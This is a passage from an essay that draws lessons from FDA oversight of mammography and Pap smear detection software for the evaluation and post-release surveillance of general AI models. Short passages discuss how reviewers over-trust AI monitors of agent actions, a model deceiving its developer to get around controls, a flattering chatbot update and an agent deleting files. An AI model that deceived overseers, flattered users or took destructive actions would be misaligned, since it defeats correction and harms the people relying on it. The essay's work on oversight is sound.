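Even the gain of two cancers may be an overestimate. The clinics' actual detection rate rose from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a gain of half a cancer per 10,000. Allowing for chance, the change in sensitivity is consistent with anything from about two fewer cancers found to five more.

The FDA's 1998 announcement had implied a gain of about four, which is within that range, so Fenton's study did not disprove the promised gain in cancers found. It did contradict R2's finding that radiologists did not recall more women after their clinics installed the device. In Fenton's seven clinics, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%.

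Per 10,000 mammograms, radiologists also found four more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and between three and four fewer invasive cancers. Chance could explain either change. CAD programs are good at marking the tiny specks of calcium that often accompany DCIS.

Fenton and colleagues also estimated an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. This suggests the software made radiologists worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, not just more likely to recall women. But the comparison also includes the 36 clinics that never used CAD, so it depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics.

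### The objections and the later data

Supporters of CAD objected at once. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, collected their arguments for the news site AuntMinnie. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, pointed out that the radiologists who used CAD had less experience than those at the other clinics, and that their patients had a lower risk of cancer. These differences are a problem for comparisons between clinics, but they matter much less for the table above. It compares seven clinics before and after they adopted CAD, and their patients and radiologists changed little between the two periods.

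Destounis also thought that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Fenton replied that the clinics had used it for 18 months on average, and that leaving out the first three months did not change the results. A learning period of 18 months would also harm the women screened during it.

The disagreement about DCIS is harder to settle. Stephen Feig, a radiology professor at the University of California, Irvine, argued that most DCIS found by mammography becomes invasive, so finding more of it was a benefit. Fenton answered that many of these tumours may grow too slowly to cause harm, and that ordinary mammograms might catch others in time. Counting detected cancers can't show who is right, because the count includes both tumours that would cause harm and tumours that wouldn't.

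Critics also said the software was old. Fenton's group responded in 2011 with *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, which covers 1.6 million mammograms through 2006. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, 25 of the study's 90 clinics used CAD, for 27.5 months on average. Specificity at these clinics fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, or about 50 extra false alarms per 10,000 women, compared with 300 in the first study. The critics were partly right, since the first study had exaggerated the lasting harm. But sensitivity did not improve, so there was still no sign of the promised benefit.

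Other data were more favourable to CAD. Karla Kerlikowske of the University of California, San Francisco, combined estimates from several studies and calculated that, for every 10,000 women, CAD would find five more cancers and cause 119 more false alarms. In 2013, Health Imaging reported another study by Fenton's group, in which Medicare patients whose clinics used CAD had more DCIS, more follow-up tests and invasive cancers at an earlier stage. Supporters had hoped for this shift to an earlier stage, but finding more small, slow-growing tumours would produce the same pattern without saving lives.

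### CAD in place of a second reader

English screening centres normally have two people read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports CADET II, a trial that tested whether software could replace one of the two readers. It enrolled 31,057 women at three centres. For 28 in every 30 women, staff read the mammogram once with two readers and once with a single reader using CAD, so the two methods could be compared on the same images.

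In one study, two readers found 199 cancers and one reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) found 198. Two readers recalled 3.4% of women and one reader with CAD recalled 3.9%, or about 50 more per 10,000. The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* judged this the only study on the question good enough to include in its formal grading of the evidence.

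The review also reports that the two methods agreed on 170 cancers. Two readers therefore found 29 that the single reader with CAD missed, and the single reader with CAD found 28 that two readers missed. These numbers add up to 227, the total the trial used to calculate sensitivities of 87.7% and 87.2%. As in the AutoPap trial, the total leaves out any cancers that both methods missed, so both figures are too high.

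CADET II showed that CAD could replace a second reader, while the American studies measured what CAD adds to a single reader. CADET II had no group with a single reader and no software, so it does not directly contradict them. Still, if a second reader finds extra cancers, CAD must have found about as many in England, and American clinics saw no such gain. One possible reason is that the English readers were better at dismissing false marks, since they recalled far fewer women to begin with. Even so, the software did not save money in Britain, according to an analysis cited in the review of CAD in clinical settings. Equipment, training and extra assessments cost more than the software saved in readers' time.

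### No gain with digital mammograms

By 2015, researchers had enough data from digital mammography to answer most of the remaining objections. A team led by the radiologist Constance Lehman compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it.

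Allowing for chance, the effect of CAD on sensitivity was between a loss of five percentage points and a gain of one. Unlike Fenton's first study, this one was large enough to rule out a gain of eight points, provided the two groups of women were comparable. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for age, the time since the last mammogram and other factors, but clinics may still have used CAD more often for difficult cases. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

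The most worrying result was that 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without had lower sensitivity with it (83.3% versus 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. But comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between readers, the usual explanation for such a gap.

Medical Xpress' *Researcher advocates ending Medicare coverage of controversial mammography tool* (2015) reports that Fenton, in an editorial published with the study, called for Medicare to stop covering CAD. Lehman's team put the national cost of CAD at over $400 million a year. In 2017, when the software had been on sale for almost 19 years, Medicare stopped paying a separate fee for CAD and included it in the payment for the mammogram.

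### Faster reading of Pap smears

The main appeal of automating Pap smear reading was speed. *MAVARIC*, a British trial published in 2011 by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, compared manual reading with the ThinPrep Imaging System and FocalPoint, a successor to AutoPap. Both systems show a technician selected fields of each slide. In the main part of the trial, laboratories read the same women's samples both ways, and the researchers compared how many women with moderate or severe precancerous lesions each method found.

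Assisted reading was about 8% less sensitive than manual reading. It raised productivity by 60% to 80%, but the researchers did not think this justified missing more disease and recommended against using the systems for primary screening. Labmedica's *Manual cytology preferred to automatic method* reports that technicians preferred manual reading because they found assisted reading monotonous.

The ThinPrep system had looked better in Cytyc's trial before approval, when it found 5.8 percentage points more of the high-grade lesions than manual reading did, although chance could explain that gain. That trial used experts' readings of the slides as its reference standard, whereas MAVARIC used disease found in the women. MAVARIC also combined results from two systems, so it does not show exactly how the ThinPrep system performed.

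The pace of work may also cause such gaps. The American label for the ThinPrep system allowed a technician to read up to 200 slides a day, twice the legal maximum for manual reading. Gutierrez (2016), an FDA official, explains in the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues* that such ceilings came from the makers' premarket workload studies. The studies recorded each technician's hours and how many slides of each kind they read, but not the time spent on each slide.

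The time per slide matters because a slide with a suspicious cell also needs a full review. FDA's later rule allows 2.4 minutes for a slide that needs only the selected fields reviewed and 7.2 minutes for one that needs both steps. A technician who reads 200 slides in eight hours has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. If 40 of the 200 need a full review, the work should take 672 minutes, or more than 11 hours. A technician who has to finish in eight hours can save the most time by deciding that a doubtful cell doesn't need a closer look.

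CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes an experiment in which technicians read slides for three weeks as fast as they could without feeling that their work suffered. For the next two weeks, they had to read 15% more. They did not know the purpose of the study, and colleagues reread every slide to find what they had missed. As the workload rose, the technicians fully reviewed a smaller share of slides, found fewer abnormalities and missed a larger share of the abnormal slides. Performance was significantly worse above 100 slides a day.

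Elsheikh (2012) told federal advisers that reported gains in technicians' productivity with the device ranged from almost nothing to more than 200%. The studies that found a significant rise in sensitivity showed only modest gains in speed. In a comparison of different workloads, the device consistently helped technicians find more high-grade lesions when they read 60 to 103 slides a day. The same device could therefore improve screening in one laboratory and harm it in another where technicians worked faster.

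FDA published *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* in July 2010, seven years after it approved the ThinPrep system. Laboratories had been counting slides in different ways, and many supervisors had not set a limit for each technician as the law required. FDA told laboratories to count a slide as half if the technician reviews only the selected fields, as one if the technician does only a full manual review, and as one and a half if the technician does both. The total may not exceed 100 in a working day of at least eight hours.

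If a share *f* of the slides needs both steps, the rule allows 100 / (0.5 + *f*) slides a day, which is 200 if none do, 143 if 20% do and 125 if 30% do. Each full review now lowers the number of slides a technician may read that day, which reduces the pressure to skip full reviews.

FDA also warned that the daily maximum was never a target, and Hologic (2021) repeats this warning on the ThinPrep system's label. But the limit may still be too high for some technicians. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 of them, and Gutierrez reports that the median time for a full review was consistent with a limit of about 100 slides a day, but the slowest quarter needed longer. Gutierrez suggested having the system calculate a personal limit from each technician's recent speed.

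The evidence on cytology has since become more mixed. In *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology*, Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) summarise the evidence as showing that assisted reading is equal to manual reading overall, though results vary between studies. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women in China, found that newer software was more sensitive than manual reading and almost as specific.

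### A better result in Sweden

Newer mammography software has also done better than the old. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system marked suspicious areas for radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which was used to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. The trial compared this with the normal practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other.

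Early results from the trial were favourable. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But the extra cancers found at screening may be harmless. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported these in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

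| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 10,000 women | 64 | 50 |
| Interval cancers, per 10,000 women | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than screening without AI, allowing for up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its limit of 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. That is the best estimate, but it is based on only 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The higher sensitivity is firmer evidence of a benefit.

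AI-supported screening found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women but was followed by only two fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Standard screening might have found some of the other 12 at the next round, in which case those women gained earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The next round of screening will help distinguish these explanations. If most of the extra cancers were found early, the AI group should have fewer left to find.

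The trial doesn't show why this software did better than the ImageChecker. The newer programs are trained on far more images, but the Swedish clinics also used the software differently, concentrating the second reading on the women at highest risk. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial tested only one AI system with one make of mammography machine, so other clinics may see smaller gains.

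Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and did not recall more women when they used it. The study was not randomised, so radiologists may have used AI for different kinds of cases, but the results suggest that AI can also improve detection outside a trial.

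### Whether clinicians lose skill

None of these studies measured how doctors who are used to CAD perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined this in colonoscopy, where doctors use CAD to mark possible growths on live video from the bowel and, in most randomised trials, find more growths with its help. At four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

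Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the centres did not choose at random which patients had a colonoscopy without AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. One observational study can't establish that the doctors lost skill, but a drop of six percentage points is large enough to justify a randomised trial.

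Loss of skill could also make the results of an ordinary reader study misleading. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients unaided and 34% with software. After a year of regular use, they find them in 22% unaided and 30% with software. The measured benefit has grown from six percentage points to eight, although patients now get worse care with the software than they did a year earlier. Only a comparison with the doctors' original performance would reveal this.

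### Why practice differed from the tests

CAD influences radiologists through what it leaves unmarked as well as what it marks. In a reader study, Taplin and colleagues (2006) found that radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if CAD had not marked it. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of Fenton's 2007 study who also had a financial interest in R2, told Ridley that his advice to radiologists was to "trust your readings" when they see something suspicious that CAD has not marked.

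People who supervise general AI models face the same temptation to look only at what the software flags. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitoring program flags nine of the ten along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. A reviewer would see about 1,009 flags a day, only one in 112 of them correct, and might stop looking for the harmful action the program missed. Testing the monitor alone would show 90% sensitivity but not how reviewers respond to it. An evaluator should also plant harmful actions, including some that the monitor doesn't flag, and measure how many of them reviewers catch after several weeks on the job.

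Tests also make devices look better than they are in practice because they include a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them cancers that screening had missed. CAD raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1% but also raised recalls of healthy women from 16.9% to 23.9%, which meant about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If the same changes occurred in ordinary screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer, there would be about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Developers who test a model on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests should likewise work out what its error rates would mean at the proportion of harmful requests they expect in use.

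Incentives and workload are harder to reproduce in a test because they depend on the buyer. Medicare paid clinics for using CAD, and laboratories saved money when technicians read more slides. Neither reward depended on finding more disease. An evaluator can still work out how a buyer would save the most money with a product and test it under those conditions. If a company plans to let an engineer approve 200 AI-written code changes a day, the evaluator should hide faults among 200 changes and give the engineer one day to review them. If the engineer catches the faults only when reviewing 60 changes a day, the developer should state that limit and not advertise the product for faster review.

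A developer that releases a new model every few months can't spend a year on such tests to see whether its users grow careless. It could run a short test before release and repeat it with early customers before allowing the model to work with less supervision. Budzyń and colleagues' result suggests that the developer should also measure how well people work without the model before they start to depend on it, since it can't measure that baseline later.

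CAD often helped less in clinics than it had in tests, but a model with dangerous capabilities may help an attacker more after release than it helped the novices in an uplift study, because people have time to find better prompts, add tools and share what works. The Swedish trial likewise showed good results from software in a role that the early American clinics had never tried. A low uplift result therefore applies to the methods people used in the study, and an evaluator should repeat the test when better methods appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

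## What surveillance after release can and cannot see

University researchers discovered the extra false alarms from mammography CAD by linking clinics' records to cancer registries. The FDA's own surveillance relies mainly on people who notice a problem with a device and report it. This works well for a pump that stops but much less well for software that makes a clinician slightly worse at finding disease.

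### Reports, recalls and ordered studies

Manufacturers must tell FDA when one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. According to RAPS, they have 30 calendar days to report after learning of an event, or five work days for the most urgent events. Hospitals have ten work days. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals report device-related deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, but report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, or to FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is.

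Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily, but few do, according to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The FDA receives over two million reports a year from all sources, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. It publishes them in a database called MAUDE.

In a recall, a company corrects a product or removes it from the market. For example, in September 2018 Becton Dickinson warned laboratories that FocalPoint, its Pap smear reader, might not start in rooms colder than 15°C. According to FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (2018), the fault could not harm anyone, because a machine that doesn't start releases no results and the laboratory reads the slides by hand. The recall covered 1,063 units, and the company sent labels with a higher minimum temperature.

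The MAVARIC trial had found a more serious problem, a loss of sensitivity with FocalPoint and the ThinPrep Imaging System. But the machines in that trial were working as designed, so the companies had no defect to correct.

FDA can also order a maker to study a product that is already on sale. Section 522 of the federal law on devices allows this for class II and III devices under certain conditions, such as when a failure would pose a serious risk. FDA can also make monitoring a condition of a PMA. Sandalow and colleagues note that such continuing duties are less common for devices cleared through 510(k), the route that most CAD products now take.

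### Why FDA declined to require post-market data

When FDA proposed moving CADe for mammograms and several other images into class II, one of the two commenters supported the change but wanted more special controls. Under these controls, makers would collect data after release where necessary, so that FDA could compare a device's performance in clinics with the results in its 510(k). Clinicians would retrain periodically, and a quality assurance process would check that each device still performed as expected.

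FDA rejected all of these in its final order of January 2020. It said it had regulated the devices for nearly 20 years without requiring post-market studies and had seen no signals that such studies were necessary. It had received no adverse-event reports about the devices in ten years, and it could still order a study under section 522 if a problem arose.

The first reason is circular, because 20 years without required studies does not show what those studies would have found. The second is hard to reconcile with the research on mammography CAD. By 2020, Fenton's and Lehman's teams had published results from hundreds of thousands of mammograms that showed more false alarms or no benefit, and the final order does not mention them. FDA could have replied that those results came from older software, but the data from clinics that the commenter had asked for would have shown whether newer software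 did better.

### Why an absence of reports proves little

Suppose the software doesn't mark a cancer, and a radiologist who would have found it unaided misses it as a result. FDA will hear of this only if, after the later diagnosis, someone looks at the earlier mammogram again, checks what the software marked on it, decides that the software was partly to blame, and files a report. If the chances of these steps are 1 in 10, 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, the chance of a report is 1 in 10,000. These figures are invented but plausible.

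Now suppose the software causes 1,000 extra misses, each with this chance of leading to a report. The probability that FDA receives no report at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. There would have to be about 30,000 extra misses before FDA had a 95% chance of receiving even one report. An official who had thought it equally likely that the software caused 1,000 extra misses or none should still put the probability of the misses at about 47.5% after hearing nothing. For a device whose failures users recognise and report one time in 100, the same silence would be convincing, because 1,000 failures would almost certainly produce a report.

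An extra false alarm is even less likely to reach FDA. The woman returns for more images and learns that she is healthy. American clinics in Fenton's study recalled about one woman in ten even before they had CAD, so neither she nor her doctor has any reason to suspect the software. In its April 2026 letter refusing Harrison.ai's petition, FDA noted that performance failures such as false positives do not appear in the records as adverse events, as Aguilar (2026) reports in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* for the health news site STAT.

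The reporting rules also depend on the idea of a malfunction, which fits this kind of software badly. A program with a stated sensitivity of 85% is working as its label describes when it misses about one cancer in seven. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from that one patient whether the device was wrong. But if it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable, and a system that collects reports on individual patients will not reveal this.

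FDA can reasonably defend its 2020 decision. The special controls still required evidence before release, and compulsory studies afterwards could have been very expensive without showing much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, researchers need about 900 cancers from before the change and 900 from after it. At five cancers per 1,000 women, that means 180,000 mammograms in each period, far more than a small company's customers would read. This is a good reason not to make every company run its own study, but it is also a reason to pool data from many clinics.

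Section 522 is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because something has to prompt FDA to use it. If the agency waits for adverse-event reports, it will seldom order a study of a detection aid.

In its 2026 letter, FDA also weakened its own earlier reasoning. Carey reports that the agency did not accept that radiologists readily notice when CAD gets worse. If they cannot readily notice a decline, we cannot expect them to report it, and ten years without reports is weak evidence of how often errors occur. According to Becker's Hospital Review, FDA also cited the limitations of post-market monitoring as a reason to keep reviewing these devices before release.

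### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices that FDA had cleared through 510(k) to 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Their users can often discover a mistake by repeating the test or comparing it with another one.

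By contrast, the researchers found two reports for the main category of triage software and none for the CADe category that FDA had moved to class II. Most of these CADe products could use the 510(k) route only from 2020, so the lack of reports covers a short period. One would also expect no reports if people rarely trace errors to the software, whether or not it works well.

A missed diagnosis does sometimes reach the database. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, which uses heart scans to assess blood flow. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed the result had been wrong. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. A second test soon exposed this error. A woman whose mammogram is wrongly read as normal may not have another for a year or two, and by then it can be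 hard to tell whether the cancer was visible on the first one.

The reports can also make a device look more dangerous than it is. Two of the 943 reports were about deaths. Both people had used the glucose monitor, and neither family blamed the device. Babic and colleagues point out that a product may have many reports because its maker is unusually diligent or because many people use it. The event date was missing from 32% of the reports, and the location was missing from all of them.

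Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates FDA's accountability for AI devices as "strong", citing its public reviews, its power to order recalls and the MAUDE database. The rating fairly describes FDA's powers, but MAUDE can only help FDA deal with problems that somebody has recognised and reported.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted only 43 recalled devices out of 903, although both teams started from FDA's 2024 list. They probably matched recalls to devices in different ways. The US health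 department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee's figures.

Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. That figure exaggerates how early recalls tend to come, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one. Lee and colleagues accounted for this by calculating how many devices would remain free of recalls over time. About 3.4% had their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The risk was therefore highest soon after release, which suggests that many of the faults were already there when FDA cleared the devices.

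Both studies also compared recalls of devices with and without published clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. In Ren's study, companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but adjusting for other features of the devices made the difference much smaller and less certain. Better testing may prevent recalls, but companies that test more may also differ in other ways.

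In Ren's study, 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE, a more telling result for CAD. The companies must have learned of many of these faults in some other way, such as through their own tests. Companies had recalled 2.1% of purely software products, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with a physical device. Software may be safer, but its faults are also harder to notice and easier to fix quietly. Lee's study left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

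### Registries and accreditation

In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Sandalow and colleagues, the agency wanted practical methods for detecting and dealing with changes in performance, especially methods already used on a large scale. The commenter had asked for something similar before the 2020 order, but FDA's request does not require makers to collect any data.

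Radiologists have begun to build their own system for monitoring AI after release. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares the performance of AI products at each participating site with national benchmarks. The ACR also recognises practices that use AI safely and effectively, through a scheme called ARCH-AI. In February 2026 it was drafting standards for a future accreditation programme, which would check how a practice manages its AI before, during and after the introduction of a product.

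A registry can detect some problems quickly. Suppose a program normally flags 8% of chest scans, and one hospital's rate rises to 14% after it installs a new scanner. In 500 scans, the hospital would see about 70 flags instead of 40, far more than chance would explain. The registry would show this change even if nobody knew which patients were ill.

A loss of sensitivity is harder to find. If a registry compares the software's output only with the radiologist's report, a cancer that both missed counts as agreement. The registry would have to link its records to later diagnoses, as Fenton's team did, and wait for those diagnoses.

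The other difficulty is getting sites to participate. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, ACR recommended that FDA let companies sell exempted products only if they could send data to an independent national registry, and only to sites that had agreed by contract to take part. It also asked for public summaries of the results. FDA refused the petition, so these conditions never took effect. Since nobody pays practices to monitor AI, a voluntary registry will probably overrepresent large, well-equipped hospitals, where the software may work better than elsewhere.

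Few AI devices have undergone trials that would make up for weak surveillance. The August 2026 article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts the number at three.

### Incident reporting for general AI models

Developers of the most capable general AI models now have reporting duties too. The European Union's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report. California's act has its own deadlines, and New York's will apply from January 2027.

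| Rules | Type of incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
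| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The European deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the rules have the same weakness as FDA's. Somebody must first connect the harm to the model. A person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and dies months later may never have told anyone where the advice came from.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, for example after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This part of the definition resembles FDA's rule on malfunctions. It is valuable because the first real disaster may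 be too large to learn from safely.

FDA publishes its device reports, but California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report embarrassing events or security weaknesses, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether several developers have reported the same type of failure.

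### Misuse reports, incident databases and usage monitoring

Some developers publish accounts of people who have misused their models. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Such reports help defenders recognise a method of attack, but they do not show how common misuse is, because a company that looks harder will find more. If a developer reports no misuse, its users may be careful, or it may not be checking for misuse.

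Public databases collect reports of incidents involving many developers' AI systems. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories and submissions from the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. These databases are a good source of ideas for what to test. But if the number of incidents doubles in a year, the cause could be worse models, more users or greater interest from journalists.

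Developers can also analyse how people use their models from a record of nearly every use, which FDA never had for CAD. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people a week.

This figure helps in deciding how much effort to put into handling such conversations well, but it does not show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less likely to harm themselves. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so among 800 million people, about 1,400 would die by suicide each week even if chatbots had no effect. A transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged one person to harm themselves, which is reason enough to change the chatbot. But researchers would have to compare groups of people to learn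 whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

The same distinction applies to many other harms. People notice some as they happen but can detect others only by comparing outcomes across groups.

| Example | Can anyone notice it in a single case? | What would show how large the problem is |
|---|---|---|
| A Pap smear reader will not start | Yes, the technician sees it at once | A count of failures and of machines in use |
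| An AI agent deletes a company's files | Yes, the company finds them missing | A count of such losses and of tasks attempted |
| Detection software causes extra false alarms | Almost never | Recall rates with and without the software |
| A coding model introduces slightly more security flaws | Seldom, and usually long afterwards | Flaw rates in similar code from different sources |
| A chatbot makes some ill people wait longer before seeing a doctor | Almost never | Delays among similar people with and without the chatbot |

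Incident reporting is a reasonable system for the first two. A better form or a shorter deadline would make little difference for the others, because no one knows there is anything to report.

### What active surveillance would need

To find the less visible harms, someone has to collect data on all uses, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong. They first need a denominator, the number of times people used the product. FDA sometimes requires one, as when it approved SimpleScreen CRC, a test for colorectal cancer, and told the maker to supply distribution figures to "serve as a denominator" for adverse events. For a general AI model, the total number of users would be too crude. If a model gives dangerous advice about medicines, the relevant denominator is the number of conversations about medicines.

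A comparison group is just as important, and developers can set one up more easily than the researchers who studied CAD. Fenton and Lehman had to allow for differences between clinics and patients. A developer can spend two weeks giving a new version to a random sample of users while the rest stay on the old one. Suppose the old version gives seriously harmful advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new version does so in 1.2 of every 10,000. The developer would need about 4.3 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could collect that many in a day, but an outside researcher probably never could.

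The developer also has to measure the right outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. Before the release, OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable figures. A milder version of this change might have produced no complaints.

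Surveillance also needs a record of which version each person used. Suppose ten versions of a model are used equally often, and one of them causes a certain error twice as often as the others. The overall rate of that error would rise by only 10%, which analysts could easily mistake for chance. For CAD, the record should include the software version, the cut-off and the marks the radiologist saw. For a general AI model, it should also include the developer's hidden instructions, the safeguards and the tools the model could use, since a change to any of these can alter its behaviour.

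Researchers who do not work for the developer need access to usage data. A company that finds a small increase in harm from its most profitable product has a financial reason to keep analysing the data until the increase disappears. The EU code of practice asks developers to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators access to the models for this purpose. Evaluators can test a model with that access, but they would need usage data to see what happens to people.

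Privacy is the strongest objection to studying chatbot conversations, which can be more intimate than medical records. Researchers could reduce the risk by sending their analysis to the developer, which would run it on its own computers and return only totals for large groups. An auditor would have to check that the developer ran the analysis correctly. To study harms outside the conversation, such as a late diagnosis, researchers would also need to link usage to health records, which they should do only with each person's consent. Volunteers may differ from other users, but a study of 50,000 volunteers would still be more informative than waiting for reports.

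When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer does not see the conversations or know how many there are, so investigators would have to start with the harm. Hospitals could ask poisoned patients where they got their information, and security agencies could record which models attackers had used. Investigators would also need to ask similar people who had not been harmed which models they had used. Otherwise, a popular model would look dangerous merely because many people use it.

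## How far the comparison holds

FDA regulated CAD under conditions that often do not apply to general AI models. For example, someone could retrain a general model to remove its safeguards or use it to attack a hospital, which nobody does with a mammography program. These differences weaken some lessons from FDA's record with CAD, strengthen others and reverse a few.

### Many uses and few right answers

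Because a CAD device has one intended use, its maker knows which patients, readers and outcomes to study. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that general models have no such defined use, and that it is hard to evaluate a system's safety and effectiveness without knowing the full range of its uses. This makes the most useful rule in the CAD record, that evidence should match the use, harder to apply. An evaluator can still apply part of the rule by testing for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps novices to grow a virus, which is as specific a question as whether software helps radiologists to find lung nodules.

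A list of dangers includes only those that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not allow for a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug regulators have a better idea of where to look. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs extensively, for instance, and have standard ways to measure it. CAD is easier still to evaluate, because its main dangers are missing disease and raising false alarms. Many dangers of general AI have no accepted measure or known probability, so lessons that rely on a numerical pass mark apply less well to it, except perhaps in cybersecurity.

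Most CAD products also have a clinician to catch their mistakes, which is partly why FDA accepted fairly small studies. A general AI model working as an agent may delete a file or send a payment before anyone checks, so FDA's leniency is a poor precedent for such agents. The lesson of AutoPap, that a system needs new evidence before it works without a human reader, applies even more strongly to them.

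### Misusers and bystanders

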